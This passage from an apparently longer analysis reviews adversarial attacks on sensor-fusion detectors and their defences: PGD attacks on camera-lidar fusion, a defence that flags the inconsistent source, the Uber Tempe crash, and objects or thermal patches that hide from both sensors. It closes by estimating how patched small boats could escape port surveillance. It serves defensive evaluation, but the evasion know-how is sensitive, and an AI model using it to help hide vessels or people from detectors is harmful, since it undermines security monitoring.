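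An attacker can do much more damage with a much smaller change. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, attacked detectors that combine a colour image, a lidar depth map and a second depth map calculated from a pair of cameras. They used projected gradient descent and changed each value in one source by at most 16 of 256 steps. The table shows average precision for cars:

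| How the detector combines its sources | No attack | Colour image attacked | Lidar map attacked | Camera depth map attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained on all three | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Average of three networks' outputs | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Network trained to find the odd one out | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Network without the attacked source | – | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

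The bottom row shows that the two untouched sources contained enough information to find the cars. The ordinary detectors failed because they kept using the attacked source, and they did little better than a single-source detector under the same attack.

When a detector averages the raw outputs of several networks, one attacked network can outweigh the others because those outputs have no fixed upper or lower limit. Suppose two networks each give a truck a score of +3, where anything above zero means "truck", and the attacked network gives −12. The average is −2, so the detector misses the truck, although two of the three networks found it. If each network instead gave a confidence between 0 and 1, the same scores would become 0.95, 0.95 and almost 0, with an average of 0.64. Developers can therefore prevent much of this damage by limiting how far one source can move the result, although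 this loses some information about how strong the evidence is.

Yang and colleagues instead added a small network that compares the three sources and estimates which one, if any, is inconsistent with the others. The detector then relies mostly on a combination that excludes that source. In tests with adaptive attacks, where the attacker knew the defence, the added network correctly identified the attacked source in 93% to 98% of cases and recognised unaltered data in 96%. The team had to train only about 3% of the model on attacked data, so the method takes much less computation than full adversarial training.

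How well the defence works depends on how much information the sources share. In another test, a network identified actions in kitchen videos from the picture, the movement and the sound. Attacking any one of the three reduced its accuracy from 30% to zero, and the defence restored it to only 17–22%. The sound of a tap is little help in checking whether the picture of a pan is genuine. For the same reason, comparing a port's camera with its radar would probably help little against a mislabelled boat.

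The defence also requires at least three sources. With two, the software can detect a disagreement but has no majority to show which source is wrong. All the attacks were digital and changed one source at a time. Two of the three sources came from cameras, so a pattern painted on a real car could have altered both and left the lidar as the source that disagreed.

### Correct measurements lost without an attack

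Fusion software can also discard correct information even when every sensor works. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash and its lidar shortly afterwards, which left enough time to stop.

The software changed her label several times, between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and never labelled her a pedestrian. After each change it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. Calculating a direction of movement requires at least two positions, so the software kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. Most of the time it predicted that she would stay still or continue along the next lane. It recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one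 second before reacting, a delay intended to prevent unnecessary braking. The safety driver was not watching the road.

An attacker could exploit the same design, though nobody attacked this car. A pattern could make a camera's label for a boat alternate between "yacht" and "fishing boat". If the software started a new track whenever the label changed, the boat's approach to a berth would keep disappearing from the record, even if the radar still tracked the boat. A port can avoid this by storing the radar track separately and keeping it when the label changes.

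### One object that misleads two sensors

The case for several sensors rests largely on the assumption that an attacker cannot defeat them all at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues tested this assumption on self-driving car software in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021). A sticker changes an object's colours but not the lidar's distance measurements, so the researchers changed the object's shape, which affects both sensors. They optimised slightly deformed versions of ordinary objects, including a traffic cone that looks a little worn, so that neither the camera's network nor the lidar's would detect them.

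In tests on recorded driving scenes, the objects evaded both sensors in more than 90% of cases. In smaller physical tests, the team first drove a car with a lidar past a 3D-printed cube 75 centimetres wide. The network detected the altered cube in one of 108 lidar frames and a plain one in 84 of 99. The team then lost access to the car, so it tested both sensors together on a model road with a cone at less than a sixth of full size. The altered cone evaded both sensors at 18 of 20 positions, while they detected a normal cone at 19. With so few positions, the 95% confidence interval for the attack's success rate runs from 68% to 99%.

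In a driving simulator, a car running the Apollo software of the Chinese company Baidu hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the normal one every time. The 100 runs used the same cone on the same road, so they show that the result is repeatable but not that it would hold elsewhere. More important for sensor fusion, neither sensor's network detected the altered cone in any frame, so no voting rule for combining their results could have helped.

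Cao and colleagues had full access to the networks. An object made to attack one lidar network also worked on another version at 17 of 20 positions, but both versions came from Baidu. The team tested only software that combines finished detections by fixed rules, so its results do not show how well the attack works on a jointly trained network. With the best simple defence, smoothing the sensor data, 66% of attacks still succeeded, even though they were not designed to get round it.

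Visible and thermal cameras can fail together in a similar way. The TNO overlay for visible video barely affected the infrared detectors, but it was not designed to. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) put patches of white insulating material on a person's clothes. The patches appear white to a visible camera and cold to a thermal one, so the team optimised their shape to mislead both. They counted an attack as successful only if both the visible and infrared detectors missed the person.

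In simulation, the patches succeeded in 73% of 120 images with YOLOv3 and 69% with Faster R-CNN. Circles, squares and other simple shapes of the same size succeeded in only 5%, so merely covering part of the person explains little of the effect. Filming real people gave these results:

| Conditions | Both detectors missed the person |
|---|---|
| Indoors, from the front, 4 metres away | 74% |
| Turned by 15° | 67% |
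| Turned by 30° | 47% |
| From the front, 6 metres away | 71% |
| Sitting | 62% |
| Outdoors | 57% |

A turn of only 30° cut the attack's success rate by more than a third. A tank or a boat can be seen from many more angles, and at distances hundreds of times greater. Wei and colleagues also counted any detection below a confidence of 0.7 as a miss, which is a high threshold for a guard who wants to know about possible intruders. Each figure comes from about 200 frames of a 20-second recording, so the frames are not independent. In simulation, adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 50%.

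The two detectors in this test worked separately, so even an alarm that either one could trigger would not have sounded. An attacker can also use a different feature to target each sensor. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) combines a coloured pattern for the visible camera with a cold patch for the thermal one, and the adversarial clothing published in 2026 also targets both. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on the perception of autonomous vehicles, treats attacks on combined sensors as an emerging threat. None of these studies used a full-size military vehicle or a boat.

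Cao and colleagues think that adding radar to the camera and lidar would make an attack harder, but they do not consider it a fundamental cure. An object's shape also affects its radar echo, and the software that interprets a car's radar often uses a neural network too. A port's radar can detect a boat without a neural network, by finding an echo that is strong enough and moves consistently. To avoid detection, an attacker has to weaken the echo, for example by using a boat with a small hull that sits low in the water.

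A boat with such a hull could also carry a patch. Reifschneider's patches hid 18% to 29% of attack boats from the detectors they were made for or closely related ones. If the radar missed 20% of small boats and the two failures were independent, about 4% to 6% of the patched boats would escape both sensors. In rough water the radar would miss more of them, and spray would make them harder to detect on camera at the same time.
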